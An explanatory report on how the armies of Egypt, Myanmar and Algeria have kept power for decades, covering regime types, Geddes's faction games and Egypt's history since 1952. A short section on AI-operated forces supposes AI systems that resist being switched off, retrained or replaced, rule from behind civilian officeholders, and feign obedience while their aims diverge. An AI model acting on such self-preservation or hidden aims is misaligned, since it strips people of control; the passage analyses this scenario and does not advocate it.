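# Military rule that lasts: Egypt, Myanmar and Algeria, and what an AI-operated force could copy

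## What does it mean for a military to rule without governing?

Military rule is government by serving or former military officers. Most military governments are short-lived, but the armed forces of Egypt, Myanmar and Algeria have dominated politics for decades, and for much of that time the president has formally been a civilian. The latest such president is Min Aung Hlaing, whom Myanmar's parliament elected on 3 April 2026. He had commanded the armed forces since 2011 and led the 2021 coup against the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. He won 429 of 584 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar’s parliament elects ruling general as president, keeping the army in charge*.

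Myanmar's constitution, which the military imposed, bars the president from also holding the top military post, so Min Aung Hlaing gave up his command in the days before the vote and a close aide, General Ye Win Oo, took over. On 10 April parliament inaugurated Min Aung Hlaing as president and abolished the government of the junta (the group of officers that governs openly after a coup), according to the Burmese broadcaster DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing appoints Yar Pyae as new Defence Minister* (2026). On paper, Myanmar had returned to elected civilian government.

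Much else stayed as it was. Military-backed parties and army-appointed members hold a commanding majority in that parliament. One vice-president is a former general and the other comes from the pro-military Union Solidarity and Development Party. Within two weeks of the inauguration, the government declared martial law in 60 townships. When the president renewed it for 55 of them in October, he gave administrative and executive powers there to the army commander, Ye Win Oo, according to VOV's *Myanmar gia hạn thiết quân luật thêm 90 ngày tại 55 thị trấn* (2026), a report from Vietnam's state radio. Myanmar has 330 townships, so the commander is now the legal administrator of one in six, though rebel and ethnic armed groups control or operate in most of the 55. The civil war that followed the coup also continued, and *Myanmar's army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN ties* (2026)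 describes a stepped-up bombing campaign in November.

### Types of military rule

Scholars use "military rule" to mean several things, and a finding about one often doesn't hold for another. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) separates the meanings. A *military-led autocracy* is any dictatorship headed by a serving or former officer, whoever else shares power. Egypt was one from 1952, when a group of soldiers called the Free Officers seized power, until Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011. The narrower term *military regime* means a dictatorship in which a group of senior officers can constrain the leader. Brazil between 1964 and 1985 is the standard example, because its officers bargained over a planned presidential succession every few years. A *military strongman* is an officer who rules without effective constraint from other officers, as Idi Amin did in Uganda after he had many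 of them murdered.

The amount of military rule counted depends heavily on the definition. One widely used dataset classes a dictator as military if he has ever worn a uniform, which gives 1,737 country-years of military rule between 1946 and 2008 (a country-year is one country in one year). The dataset that Geddes and her co-authors built counts rule as military only if other officers could constrain the leader, which reduces the total to 575.

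Strongmen usually emerge after a takeover. At first the leader of a coup depends on his colleagues, since any officer with a few hundred troops could oust him. He has to convince them that he will share spoils and influence, and one way is to retire from active duty, because a retired general has less control over other officers' careers. Augusto Pinochet of Chile instead stayed on active duty, controlled army promotions and retirements for 16 years, and within a few years had an officer corps loyal to him.

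Min Aung Hlaing's handover matters because the presidency and the command now belong to two men, and the new commander could in principle come to constrain the president. But the commander, Ye Win Oo, was a close aide, the kind of successor one would expect a general to choose if he meant to keep his hold on the army. For Geddes and colleagues, the strongest indicator of a military regime is that the officer corps can enforce term limits and manage the succession. Myanmar has not yet faced that test under its new president.

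Egypt is hard to place for the same reason. Geddes and her co-authors do not count the Egypt of 1952 to 2011 as a military regime. PressAfrik's *Sissi promet de quitter le pouvoir en 2030* quotes Marc Lavergne, a French researcher on the Middle East, who describes today's army as a trade union of generals that works collegially, in which President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi has little more influence than the heads of the air force and the navy. He may be right, but in 2019 Sisi obtained a constitutional amendment that lengthened his term and let him stand again, which would be unexpected if officers enforced term limits. In October 2026 he promised to leave in 2030. If he does, and the generals pick his successor, Lavergne's reading will look much stronger.

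A definition of military-led autocracy based on the leader's profession would exclude Algeria today, because its president, Abdelmadjid Tebboune, is a career administrator. It would also exclude Myanmar in the years when Suu Kyi's party held office and the army kept large powers of its own. To describe an army that dominates from behind a civilian, one also needs to ask who makes the decisions.

### Ruling and governing

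A military rules without governing when it has the decisive say over the matters its officers care about most but leaves the daily work of running the country, and the blame that comes with it, to civilians. Steven Cook, a Middle East specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, examined this arrangement in *Ruling But Not Governing* (2007), a book about Egypt, Algeria and Turkey. Officers "want to rule, but not to govern", Cook wrote in an article that Dawn carried, and they keep direct control of certain instruments of political authority. CFR's summary, *Militaries in the Middle East*, adds that they have an equally strong interest in a facade of democracy, with elections, several parties and a somewhat freer press.

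The interests that Geddes and colleagues find across many countries give a fair idea of what officers care about most. Officers want good pay and quick promotion, and they resent politicians who interfere with either. They also want the army to stay united and to have no armed rival, such as a party militia or a presidential guard. Generals don't need to run civilian ministries, such as education, to secure these interests.

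Cook sees two benefits in the arrangement. It shields the army from the troubles of governing; as a contrast, he cites the Argentine military, which governed openly and ran into serious difficulty in the early 1980s. It also meets some of the public's demand for participation without changing the underlying system. In his account, that system depends more on the institutions left behind by direct military rule than on the army's soldiers and equipment. These institutions include powerful presidencies, weak legislatures, special security courts and emergency laws.

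The arrangement is risky because some people take the elections seriously. The Muslim Brotherhood, Egypt's largest Islamist movement, won a fifth of the seats in the People's Assembly in late 2005. The leadership responded by postponing local elections, backing laws that made it harder for the movement to gain legal status, and sending many of its members before military tribunals. Something similar happened on a larger scale after Cook's book came out, when the Brotherhood's Mohamed Morsi won the presidency in 2012 and the army overthrew him a year later.

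In Turkey, by contrast, the governing Justice and Development Party gradually reduced the army's influence from 2002. Parliament gained oversight of part of the procurement budget, and officers lost their places on civilian education and broadcasting boards. Cook credits the European Union's incentives. Turkey's army, one of the three he studied, was already losing its position when he wrote, so ruling without governing cannot by itself explain why an army keeps its position.

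Egypt also complicates the idea of ruling without governing, because nearly every president has been an officer. In an essay for CFR after Mubarak's fall, Cook argues that Egyptian officers leave the responsibilities and risks of governing to civilians *or* to a delegate from the armed forces. The delegate governs and takes the blame, and the officer corps can drop him if he attracts too much of it. Mubarak's fate in 2011 fits this account well.

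It is less clear whether Min Aung Hlaing is a delegate in this sense. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority in 2017, when he commanded the army. He replied that he considered himself primarily responsible for everything that happened in the country, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar will not comply with ‘inappropriate’ parts of genocide ruling*. If the army could now replace him, he is a president taking the blame on its behalf. If he still controls the army through a loyal successor, one man both rules and governs, and Cook's distinction does not currently describe Myanmar.

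### Three routes to lasting domination

Armies that last have used three methods to get from a coup to a settled position.

Officers can become civilian rulers by retiring and taking over the presidency, ministries and other civilian posts, while the army keeps its power. This is called *civilianization*. Egypt is the clearest case, as Presidents Gamal Abdel Nasser, Anwar Sadat, Mubarak and Sisi all came from the armed forces.

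An army can also build a party and write a constitution, as Myanmar's did. A *ruling party* organises support for the rulers, shares out benefits and wins elections. A constitution can grant the army *reserved powers*, which are seats, ministries, budgets or vetoes that elected politicians cannot take away. According to Geddes and colleagues, about 60% of dictators who seized power by force later created a party or allied themselves with an existing one. However, a party does not always help the army. Ben Hammou (2022), in *Why we must understand civilian participation in military rule*, points out that a party reduces the dictator's reliance on the armed forces, and a leader with his own organised following can use it against his fellow officers.

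The remaining method is to govern through civilian presidents. This creates a *civilian facade*, in which civilians hold office but the army keeps the decisive say. Algeria has had one since 1999, though the people in it have changed. Here too the army risks losing power to its partners. In Iraq, the Ba'ath party came to power through a military coup in 1968, but its officers gradually lost influence to their civilian allies, and the civilian Saddam Hussein ended up in control. In Sudan, the Islamist politician Hassan al-Turabi dominated Omar al-Bashir's government for most of the 1990s, but the officers won when Bashir and his associates sacked him. Ben Hammou adds that foreign governments that demand a "civilian" government after a coup tend to overlook how often officers hand power to an affiliated civilian party.

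All three countries have used more than one of these methods. Egypt's officer-presidents had ruling parties for decades, and after the 2013 coup the army installed a judge, Adly Mansour, as interim president until Sisi was ready to stand. Myanmar's military has its constitution and its party, and it has also twice made a general into a civilian president, Thein Sein in 2011 and Min Aung Hlaing in 2026. Algeria had officers as presidents for most of the years from 1965 to 1999, and for years it had only one legal party.

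The table lists the main dates. Algeria's starting point is debatable because the army had already helped put the first president, Ahmed Ben Bella, in power in 1962. Ben Hammou treats Algeria as a special case because its regime grew out of an armed struggle against colonial rule, in which soldiers and civilians were never clearly distinct.

| Country | First takeover | Turning points | President, late 2026 | Army command, late 2026 |
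|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1952, Free Officers | 1954 Nasser; 1970 Sadat; 1981 Mubarak; 2011 fall of Mubarak; 2012 Morsi; 2013 coup; 2014 Sisi | Abdel Fattah al-Sisi | Ashraf Salem Zaher |
| Myanmar | 1962, Ne Win | 1988 Saw Maung; 1992 Than Shwe; 2011 Thein Sein; 2016 Suu Kyi's party; 2021 coup | Min Aung Hlaing | Ye Win Oo |
| Algeria | 1965, Houari Boumediene | 1979 Chadli Bendjedid; 1992 coup; 1994 Liamine Zeroual; 1999 Abdelaziz Bouteflika; 2019 Tebboune | Abdelmadjid Tebboune | Saïd Chanegriha |

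The last two columns list office-holders, and the offices differ. In Egypt, Zaher is both commander-in-chief and defence minister, according to Egypt Independent's *Defense minister attends main phase of strategic command-post exercise* (2026), and Asharq Al-Awsat's *وزير الدفاع المصري* still lists him as minister in November. Sisi has retired from the military but presides over the council of senior commanders. He did so on the October anniversary, according to the Presidency of the Arab Republic of Egypt's *President El-Sisi Presides over Supreme Council of the Armed Forces (SCAF) Meeting*.

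In Algeria, President Tebboune, a civilian, holds the titles of commander-in-chief and defence minister, and General Chanegriha is chief of staff and minister delegate. Chanegriha installed a new regional commander on 5 October 2026 on the president's behalf, according to the state news agency APS's *General Chanegriha installs Major General Noureddine Haddad as new Commander*. Both men were still in post in late November, when La Nouvelle Tribune's *Drogue en Algérie* (2026) reported their warnings to drug traffickers. Formally, these titles put the army under firm civilian control. Evidence that the army has the decisive say has to come from what happened when presidents and generals disagreed.

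### AI-operated forces

An *AI-operated force* is an armed force in which AI systems do most of the fighting, guarding, planning and logistics that soldiers do now. No such force exists. Armies use AI for particular tasks, but every army still depends on soldiers. The three countries' methods developed around human armies, whose officers could retire into civilian jobs and whose soldiers could refuse an order. Some of those methods may work quite differently in an AI-operated force.

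This report considers two kinds of AI-operated force. A *human-commanded AI force* reliably obeys one person or a small group. A *self-directed AI force* has AI systems that pursue aims no human commander set or can change.

The distinction determines who must stay in power. If humans command the AI force, it is the commanders. Reliable obedience would mean they no longer had to fear a subordinate with a few hundred troops of his own, but they would still grow old and quarrel, and someone would have to inherit the command. The types of military rule carry over fairly directly. A single commander whom nobody can check is in the position of a strongman, and a small group whose members can block one another resembles a military regime.

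To survive, the AI systems in a self-directed force would have to prevent people from switching them off, retraining them or replacing them. They would have no retired general to make president. If they left people in office at all, the arrangement would look most like Algeria's, because civilians would hold the titles while the AI systems had the decisive say. A dataset that classifies governments by the leader's career would record it as civilian rule.

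A ruler might believe that his force reliably obeys him because it has carried out every order so far, when its aims have merely coincided with his. Outside observers, and perhaps the ruler himself, could not tell it from a reliably obedient force until he gave an order that conflicted with its aims. He would then be in the position of a civilian president facing an army he does not control.

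## Why do most military governments give up power, and which ones last?

Military regimes, in which senior officers can constrain the leader, don't last as long as democracies or other kinds of dictatorship, even though they control the country's weapons and the people trained to use them. Their leaders also lose office more often than other dictators do. Officers are trained to obey their superiors, but Geddes and colleagues note that fellow officers carry out most of these removals.

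### How long dictatorships last

The best-known figures come from Barbara Geddes, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Her 1999 paper, *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, compared 163 dictatorships in 94 countries and sorted most of them into military, party and personalist regimes. In a *party regime*, a ruling party controls policy and access to office, though other parties may legally exist. In a *personalist regime*, both depend on one leader. He may be an officer and may have founded a party, but neither the army nor the party can make decisions without him. A military strongman's regime therefore counts as personalist.

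Among the regimes that had ended by 1998, military regimes lasted 8.8 years on average, personalist regimes 15.1 and party regimes 22.7. The true gap is probably wider, because these averages leave out the regimes still in power in 1998. Those included half of the party regimes, at an average age of 35 years, but only 11% of the military regimes. Geddes also left out dictatorships that lasted less than three years, most of which were military. Eric Nordlinger, an earlier scholar who included them, found that military regimes lasted five years on average.

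*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) introduced a larger dataset of 280 dictatorships between 1946 and 2010, including the short-lived ones. The median military or personalist regime lasted eight years, compared with 14 for dictatorships in general. Personalist regimes look much less durable here than in the 1999 averages, probably in part because a few very long personal dictatorships raise the average but barely affect the median. About 13% of military regimes fall in any given year.

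Military regimes might be short-lived for reasons unrelated to the military. Many were in Latin America, for example, where incomes were relatively high and citizens may have demanded democracy more strongly. *Authoritarian Breakdown* (Geddes 2004) tests this with a statistical model of regime survival that controls for income, economic growth and region. Other things equal, a military regime was about 3.6 times as likely to break down as a personalist regime and about eleven times as likely as a party regime.

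Military regimes are also more vulnerable to economic trouble than party regimes. Geddes found in 1999 that income per head was still growing by 0.4% on average in the year before a military regime fell, whereas it had typically dropped by about 4% before a party regime fell. All 14 military regimes in power just before the oil crisis of the late 1970s had ended by 1988. Of the party regimes that didn't depend on a foreign power, 85% were still in power a decade after the crisis began.

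### Why quarrels send officers back to the barracks

Most professional soldiers care more about the survival and effectiveness of the army than about holding office, according to the research that Geddes draws on, whereas theories of politics usually assume that people in office want to stay there. Soldiers most fear a civil war in which one part of the army fights another. Geddes models these preferences as a game between two factions of an army, each of which chooses between power and the barracks. The majority slightly prefers the barracks, and the minority slightly prefers power. Each cell in the table shows the majority's payoff first and the minority's second.

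| | Minority chooses power | Minority chooses barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority chooses power** | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
| **Majority chooses barracks** | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

Both factions do better when they act together. If the minority attempts a coup alone, it fails, and its members face demotion, court martial or execution (−20). The majority also suffers, because the government then interferes more in the army's affairs (3). If the majority seizes power against the minority's opposition, the minority's members face dismissal, prison or death (−10), and the majority governs with a weakened army, many of whose members have reason to plot against it (0).

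Two outcomes are stable. When the whole army is in power, the majority's payoff would drop from 4 to 3 if it withdrew by itself, and the minority's would drop from 5 to −10. When the whole army is in the barracks, the majority's payoff would drop from 5 to 0 if it took power by itself, and the minority's would drop from 4 to −20. So each faction does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The numbers are only illustrative, and Geddes replaced them with a ranking of outcomes in the 2004 paper.

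A faction that moves first, and convincingly, can therefore take the rest of the army with it. Suppose the minority seizes the presidential palace and the television station. The majority gets a payoff of 4 if it joins and 3 if it resists, so it joins a coup it never wanted. Now suppose a military president announces elections and the majority backs him. The minority gets 4 if it goes along and −20 if it holds out, so it goes along.

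But the first move has to be believable. When Spanish officers attempted a coup in 1981, they expected the rest of the army to accept it, and Geddes thinks most of it would have. But King Juan Carlos immediately phoned the senior commanders and told them he would resist. Some sided with him out of loyalty, and others because they inferred that most of their colleagues would. One of the plotters reportedly said afterwards that next time they should cut the King's phone line.

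So far the game explains why armies move as a body, but not why a quarrel should push them out of office, since ruling together is stable. It leaves out the risk that the army will split because officers in government disagree strongly about how to handle an economic crisis or who will be the next president. Geddes does not put a probability on a split, but her payoffs can be used to calculate how high it must be before officers prefer to leave. Let *q* be the chance that a quarrel in government ends in an open split that the minority loses. For the minority, staying in power is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 5 − 15*q*, and returning to the barracks is worth 4. Once *q* exceeds one in fifteen, even the officers who enjoy ruling would rather leave. Different payoffs would move the threshold, but it will be low wherever losing a split is disastrous and barracks life is tolerable.

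Most officers who return to the barracks resume their careers with their status intact, and nervous new governments often raise their pay and budgets. Few have faced trial. When Geddes wrote in 1999, no new democracy had prosecuted more than a few people for the crimes of the old regime. An amnesty gives officers limited protection, because a later government can break the promise. Their safety depends on whether the army could still credibly threaten violence if that happened.

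### Why a ruling party holds on

Party officials, by contrast, value their party as a means of holding office. The next table lists the leader's faction first in each cell and a rival faction second.

| | Rival faction in office | Rival faction out of office |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's faction in office** | 10, 8 | 9, 3 |
| **Leader's faction out of office** | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |

Both factions do best when both hold office. If the leader shuts the rivals out, their payoff falls from 8 to 3, but they still have their connections and a government whose policies they broadly support. If both factions leave office, each gets nothing. So even a party official who is certain to lose the next quarrel does better with the party in power, and no value of *q* would make him want to give up government altogether.

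Geddes calls this a stag hunt, after a game in which hunters catch the stag only if they all cooperate. Her numbers don't quite fit that game, because in a stag hunt everyone giving up is also a stable outcome. In her version, each faction gains by holding office whatever the other does, so party rule is even more stable than a stag hunt would be.

In a personalist regime, according to Geddes's 2004 paper, the leader first decides how much to share, and his rivals then choose between supporting him and plotting. Suppose a successful plot is worth 20 to the plotters and a failed one −20. If the chance of success is 25%, plotting is worth −10 on average, and the leader can keep his rivals loyal by sharing very little. If he falls ill, his hold on the security services may weaken and the chance of a successful plot may rise to 60%. Plotting is then worth 4 on average, so he has to offer more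 than that, and he may no longer be able to. Such regimes tend to collapse when the leader is dying or the money has run out.

Changing one of the army's payoffs would remove the majority's reason to withdraw. Suppose ruling together is worth 6 to the majority instead of 4, because its members now have ministries, governorships and seats on company boards that they would lose on returning to the barracks. Both factions then prefer power, so the army stays in office whichever faction moves first. This is plausible, since Geddes names Nigeria, Thailand and Indonesia among the countries where an army career was at times a regular route to wealth, and she assumes that personal gain ranked high for most officers there.

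A serious quarrel could still make such an army give up power, because the minority would still get −10 if it lost. A party or a supply of civilian posts can reduce that loss. If the losers kept a payoff of 3, as they do in a party regime, the minority would want to leave only when its chance of losing a split exceeded one half, rather than one in fifteen. On this reasoning, an army that gives its officers good civilian jobs and looks after those who lose an argument should last longer than a junta that does neither. But these numbers are invented, so the reasoning needs support from what military rulers have actually done.

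### How military regimes end

If Geddes is right, military regimes should often end because officers choose to leave. Geddes and colleagues checked this against how dictatorships ended between 1946 and 2010. In the table, "forced out" covers coups, uprisings, insurgencies and foreign invasions. A "transitional election" is one that accompanies the change from dictatorship.

| | Military regimes | Party regimes | Personalist regimes |
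|---|---|---|---|
| Forced out | about 43% | 64% | over 90% |
| Democracy followed | nearly 62% | under 45% | under 36% |
| Incumbents ran in the transitional election | 19% | 83% | 78% |

This pattern matches the game's prediction. Most military regimes leave without being driven out, usually by holding an election among civilians in which no member of the government stands. Party leaders and personal dictators generally stand in the election themselves, and governments that do so are more likely to harass the opposition. The exact share of personalist regimes forced out is a little uncertain, since the dataset article by Geddes and colleagues puts it at more than 80%, but either figure is far above the military share.

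The table can't show that officers left because they feared a split. They might also leave because the economy is failing or because they expect better treatment if they go early. Some evidence supports the last motive. When a military regime gave way to democracy, 63% of its leaders escaped exile, prison and death immediately afterward, compared with 37% when a new dictatorship replaced it. For personalist leaders the figures were 36% and 16%. So a general in a failing junta has a fairly good reason to arrange an election before someone overthrows him. A strongman has less to gain from negotiating because he is likely to suffer either way.

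### What counts as a military regime

All these percentages come from the dataset that Geddes and her co-authors built, which defines military rule narrowly and leaves out strongmen. The broader dataset by José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Raymond Vreeland includes strongmen, who account for about half of the military rule it records. Strongmen seldom withdraw from power, so Geddes and her co-authors warn against expecting the same results from the broader data.

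The choice has led to contradictory findings. Researchers who used the broader data concluded that military dictators were the most likely to end up exiled, imprisoned or dead, while those who used the narrower data concluded that personalist dictators were. Both can be right, because the same strongmen are classified as "military" in one dataset and "personalist" in the other.

In their dataset article, Geddes and colleagues class the Egyptian regime that fell with Mubarak as a hybrid form of party regime. Egypt's six decades of officer-presidents therefore do not raise the average lifespan of military regimes, and Egypt is not really an exception to the finding that such regimes are short-lived.

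Myanmar and Algeria are also hard to classify. Geddes and colleagues cite the dictatorship that began in Myanmar in 1962 as military-led, which leaves open whether it was also a military regime in the narrow sense. The narrower dataset has a category for countries with a civilian president, such as Algeria, called *indirect military rule*, in which competitive elections choose the formal leaders while the army bars popular parties or controls key policies. *Authoritarian Regimes* (Hadenius and Teorell, 2006) likewise counts a country as military when officers control civilian leaders from behind the scenes. Under either approach, Algeria's classification depends on how much its generals decide.

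The sorting also makes military regimes look shorter-lived, because those that survive long enough to become another type leave the category. When a regime changed character, Geddes classified it in 1999 by its later and usually more stable period. If a general seizes power with a junta and falls in his fourth year, his regime counts as military. If he instead sidelines his colleagues and rules alone until his twentieth year, his whole regime counts as personalist.

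Hadenius and Teorell make a related objection about party regimes. Geddes treats a party never having lost control of the government as one sign of a party regime, so some regimes qualify partly because they have lasted. These objections suggest that the way Geddes drew the categories accounts for part of the gap between nine years and 23, but they probably don't overturn it, especially as so many party regimes were still in power.

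### Do parties keep officers in power?

For the three armies in this report, it is more useful to compare military rulers who had a party with those who did not. Regimes whose military founders later created a party lasted three times as long on average as those whose military rulers had no civilian party, according to Geddes and colleagues. A party gives the leader a counterweight to his fellow officers. It also lets him offer civilians jobs and a share in the benefits of office, which gives them a reason to support him.

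Geddes's 2004 test found a similar pattern. Six long-lived regimes that mixed military, party and personal rule had about a sixth of the breakdown risk of personalist regimes, which made them the most durable type in the study. Egypt from Nasser to Mubarak combined all three kinds of rule. But Geddes put these regimes in their own category mainly to keep them from distorting the results for the other types, and she did not mean to draw conclusions from them. Six cases are too few to show which of the three elements made the regimes last, or whether any of them did.

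The threefold difference could also arise even if parties were useless, because building a party takes time. Suppose that ten officers seize power in ten countries, that five of them fall after three years and five after twelve, and that founding a party takes five years. Only the five who last twelve years will ever have one. Regimes with a party will then have lasted four times as long as those without one, even though the parties had no effect.

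Comparisons could also overstate how much a party helps a ruler last, because strong rulers are better able to organise one. A ruler with a united army, plenty of revenue and a weak opposition would probably have lasted without a party.

But military leaders can also create parties because they are weak. In a united army, senior officers can promise their subordinates' obedience, so the leader can share power with a small group and trust the bargain. In an army divided by ethnic or personal rivalries, nobody can make that promise, so the leader has a strong reason to find civilian supporters who can balance the soldiers. If many leaders who built parties were in this position, their regimes started with worse odds of lasting than other juntas, and comparing the two groups would understate how much the parties helped.

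A fairer test than comparing average lifespans would take military regimes of the same age, with similarly united armies, and check whether those that already had a party were less likely to fall in the following year. Parties probably do help, since the faction game gives a reason why they should and the difference is large. But "three times as long" describes the regimes that had parties, and is a poor estimate of how much longer a junta would last if it founded one. We have to check in each country's history whether the party did anything when officers quarrelled or the public turned against them.

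### When one officer takes over

A military regime can also last longer if one officer escapes the control of the rest and concentrates power in his own hands, a process called *personalization*. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that personalization makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led regimes end sooner. They also confirm that military-led regimes generally don't last as long as civilian ones.

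The faction game suggests why the effect runs in opposite directions in juntas and party regimes. In a junta, fellow officers can force the leader to take the army back to the barracks, so a leader who sidelines them removes the people most likely to end the regime. In a party regime, the officials around the leader want to stay in office and will help keep the regime going, so a leader who sidelines them weakens the organisation that made it durable. The estimates in Geddes's 2004 paper fit the explanation for juntas. Regimes that mixed military and personal rule were about twice as likely to break down as purely personalist ones, while purely military regimes were 3.6 times as likely.

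As with parties, time could explain this finding, because a leader who survives longer has longer to concentrate power. If time were the whole explanation, more personalized party regimes would also last longer, but they tend to be shorter-lived. This finding is therefore harder to dismiss than the one about parties.

A strongman's long rule may do little for the officers he has sidelined, and his regime tends to end with him. Of the 51 personalist regimes that Geddes studied in 1999, only four lasted more than a short time after the dictator died or lost power, and in three of them the successor was his son or son-in-law. Geddes and colleagues also find that a regime is especially likely to reach a crisis when a powerful dictator dies. Egypt avoided such a crisis in 1981, when Islamist militants assassinated President Sadat. Mubarak, an officer and ruling-party official from Sadat's inner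 circle, quickly replaced him, and the same group went on governing by the same rules.

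## How have Egypt's officers kept power since 1952?

Power in Egypt had passed from one officer to another three times by 1981, when Mubarak took office. The Free Officers overthrew King Farouk in July 1952 and made an older general, Mohamed Naguib, the face of their government. Naguib wanted to restore parliamentary government and return the army to its barracks, but Nasser, who had organised the coup, wanted the officers to stay in power and put Naguib under house arrest in 1954. Officers then took posts in ministries and provincial governorships and, after the nationalisations of the early 1960s, in the management of state companies.

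### Three presidents and their parties

The new rulers banned the existing parties in 1953. Nasser tried two mass organisations of his own before he founded the Arab Socialist Union in 1962. He wanted to mobilise workers and the lower middle class, according to the political scientist Risa Brooks in Sayigh and Toronto's collection *Politics of Military Authoritarianism in North Africa* (2021). He also wanted a counterweight to Abdel Hakim Amer, the defence minister, who had a large following in the army. Amer still kept command of the army until Israel defeated Egypt in 1967, when Nasser dismissed him.

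Sadat inherited a party full of rivals. In May 1971, with the army on his side, he arrested its leading figures. He later broke up the party, and in 1978 he founded the National Democratic Party (NDP). He also sought support elsewhere. Brooks points to his opening of the economy, which created a class of middlemen between the state and private business, and his rehabilitation of the Muslim Brotherhood.

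The NDP served Mubarak for thirty years. Yezid Sayigh, who studies Arab armies at the Carnegie Middle East Center, describes it in *The Second Republic* (2025) as the regime's single vehicle for social control and for moving people through the elite. He adds that it gained real influence over policy and came to represent interests of its own. In Mubarak's last decade, those were largely the interests of businessmen around his son Gamal, a former banker whom many Egyptians expected to be the next president. Gamal had no military career, so a party that had supported two officer-presidents now looked likely to hand the presidency to a civilian.

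### From soldiers to riot police

Under Nasser, the army itself carried out much of the repression of domestic opponents. In 1965, for example, military investigators loyal to Amer led the round-up of the Muslim Brotherhood. After the defeat of 1967, Nasser reduced the army's role at home, and in 1969 the interior ministry set up the Central Security Forces, a riot police force made up mostly of conscripts.

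The new riot police failed their first big test in January 1977, when Sadat cut food subsidies and riots spread through the cities. He had to call out the army, and the generals reportedly insisted that he restore the subsidies first. The government then enlarged the riot police, but in 1986 thousands of their conscripts mutinied over a rumour that they would have to serve an extra year, and Mubarak needed the army to put them down.

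He kept strengthening the interior ministry anyway. Brooks writes that he gave the ministry money and status to check the army's influence, and that many generals resented this. But the arrangement also benefited the army, because Egyptians experienced bribery, beatings and torture by the police in their daily lives and seldom encountered soldiers in that way. When tanks entered Cairo in January 2011, many protesters cheered them.

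### Why the army let Mubarak fall

Protests began on 25 January 2011. Three days later crowds overwhelmed the police and burned the NDP's headquarters, and Mubarak sent in the army. On 31 January the army announced that it would not use force against the people. On 10 February the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces (SCAF), the body of senior commanders, met without Mubarak, who was formally its head. He resigned the next day and handed power to the council.

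Whether the generals would not or could not order their troops to fire is still disputed, but there is good evidence that they had reasons not to. Sayigh and Toronto report that the armed forces refused to carry out repression and left the president to depend on the police. They attribute this to the army's distrust of its rivals in the security services and to officers' belief that the president was threatening their vital interests. According to Sayigh, the generals' grievances included the government's privatisation programme, which they saw as a danger to stability, and the rise of Gamal's business friends, for which they blamed Mubarak.

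The evidence that the generals could not have ordered troops to fire is weaker. Most of the soldiers were conscripts, the crowds came from every class, and troops in Tahrir Square let protesters climb on their tanks, so an order to fire might well have split the army. But nobody has shown that a commander gave such an order and soldiers refused it. Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, the defence minister at the time, said publicly in October 2011 that no one had asked the army to shoot. His word alone is weak evidence, because he was then ruling the country as head of the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces (SCAF) and had recently testified at Mubarak's trial.

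Some soldiers did fire on civilians later. In October 2011 troops shot at and drove over mostly Christian demonstrators outside the state television building, killing more than 20. In July 2013 soldiers and police killed more than 50 supporters of Morsi outside a Republican Guard compound. In both cases the commanders could rely on a limited number of units, and much of the public disliked or feared the group the crowd belonged to. Clearing Tahrir Square in February 2011 would have taken many more soldiers, and most of the country seemed to support the protesters there.

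The generals' motives are therefore better documented than their soldiers' willingness to obey. The generals had enough reason to drop Mubarak even if every conscript would have obeyed, so their restraint doesn't show that the conscripts would have refused. Doubts about the troops may have made the decision easier.

The army lost little by abandoning Mubarak. A court dissolved the NDP in April 2011, and Sayigh notes that the army blocked the return of Gamal's circle. SCAF governed for 16 months. In June 2012, as officials counted the votes in the presidential election, it gave itself legislative power and sole control of the army's affairs by decree. The winner, Morsi, cancelled the decree in August, retired Tantawi and promoted Sisi, the head of military intelligence, to defence minister.

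### The 2013 coup

Sisi removed President Morsi on 3 July 2013, after days of huge demonstrations against him. In August the police cleared two camps in Cairo where Morsi's followers were protesting. Human Rights Watch counted more than 800 dead at the larger camp. The police again did most of the killing, but this time with the army's open support.

The economist Ishac Diwan (2020) argues in *Armed Forces in Power and in Business* that elected politicians cannot credibly promise to keep funding a large army once they are secure, so officers who foresee cuts have a motive to overthrow them early. He notes that the military's share of public spending fell from 6% to 4.3% under Morsi, which he reads as a deliberate attempt to weaken the army.

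That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Morsi governed for only a year, and the military's share could have dropped because other spending, such as fuel subsidies, was growing. Morsi's allies had also written a constitution in 2012 that protected the army's budget, its courts and its control of the defence ministry. They were trying to win the army's consent, but it overthrew them anyway. This counts against the idea that the officers were reacting to an attack on their privileges. It does fit Diwan's more general point, because a party that could write those protections could also have repealed them after winning another election or two.

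The 2013 coup also had civilian support. According to Sayigh, many middle-class Egyptians saw the Brotherhood as a threat to their way of life, and the new rulers' readiness to use violence against it was a main source of their legitimacy with this group. In 2011 the army had gained popularity with a different part of the public by holding back from violence.

### The army's legal protections

A committee drafted a new constitution in late 2013 under the interim government that the army had installed, and voters approved it in January 2014. Parliament and voters approved amendments to it in April 2019. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Long Will Egypt's Strongman President Rule?* (2019) gives the official referendum result as 88.8% in favour. The table lists the clauses that matter most to the army and the president.

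| Subject | 2014 constitution | 2019 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | Must be an officer, and is also commander-in-chief (Article 201). For two presidential terms, SCAF must approve the choice (Article 234). | SCAF's approval becomes a permanent requirement. |
| Military budget | Appears as a single figure in the state budget. A National Defence Council discusses it (Article 203). | No change. |
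| Military trials of civilians | Allowed for direct attacks on military sites, equipment, funds and personnel on duty, among other offences (Article 204). | Extended to attacks on facilities that the army protects. |
| The army's mission | To protect the country and preserve its security and territory (Article 200). | Adds safeguarding the constitution and democracy, the foundations of the state and its civilian character, and individual rights. |
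| Presidential terms | Two terms of four years (Article 140). | Two terms of six years. A special clause lengthens Sisi's current term to six years and lets him stand once more. |

The budget clause keeps parliament from examining how the army spends its money. The National Defence Council includes the president, the prime minister and several civilian ministers, but commanders hold about half the seats. The council must also be consulted on any bill concerning the armed forces.

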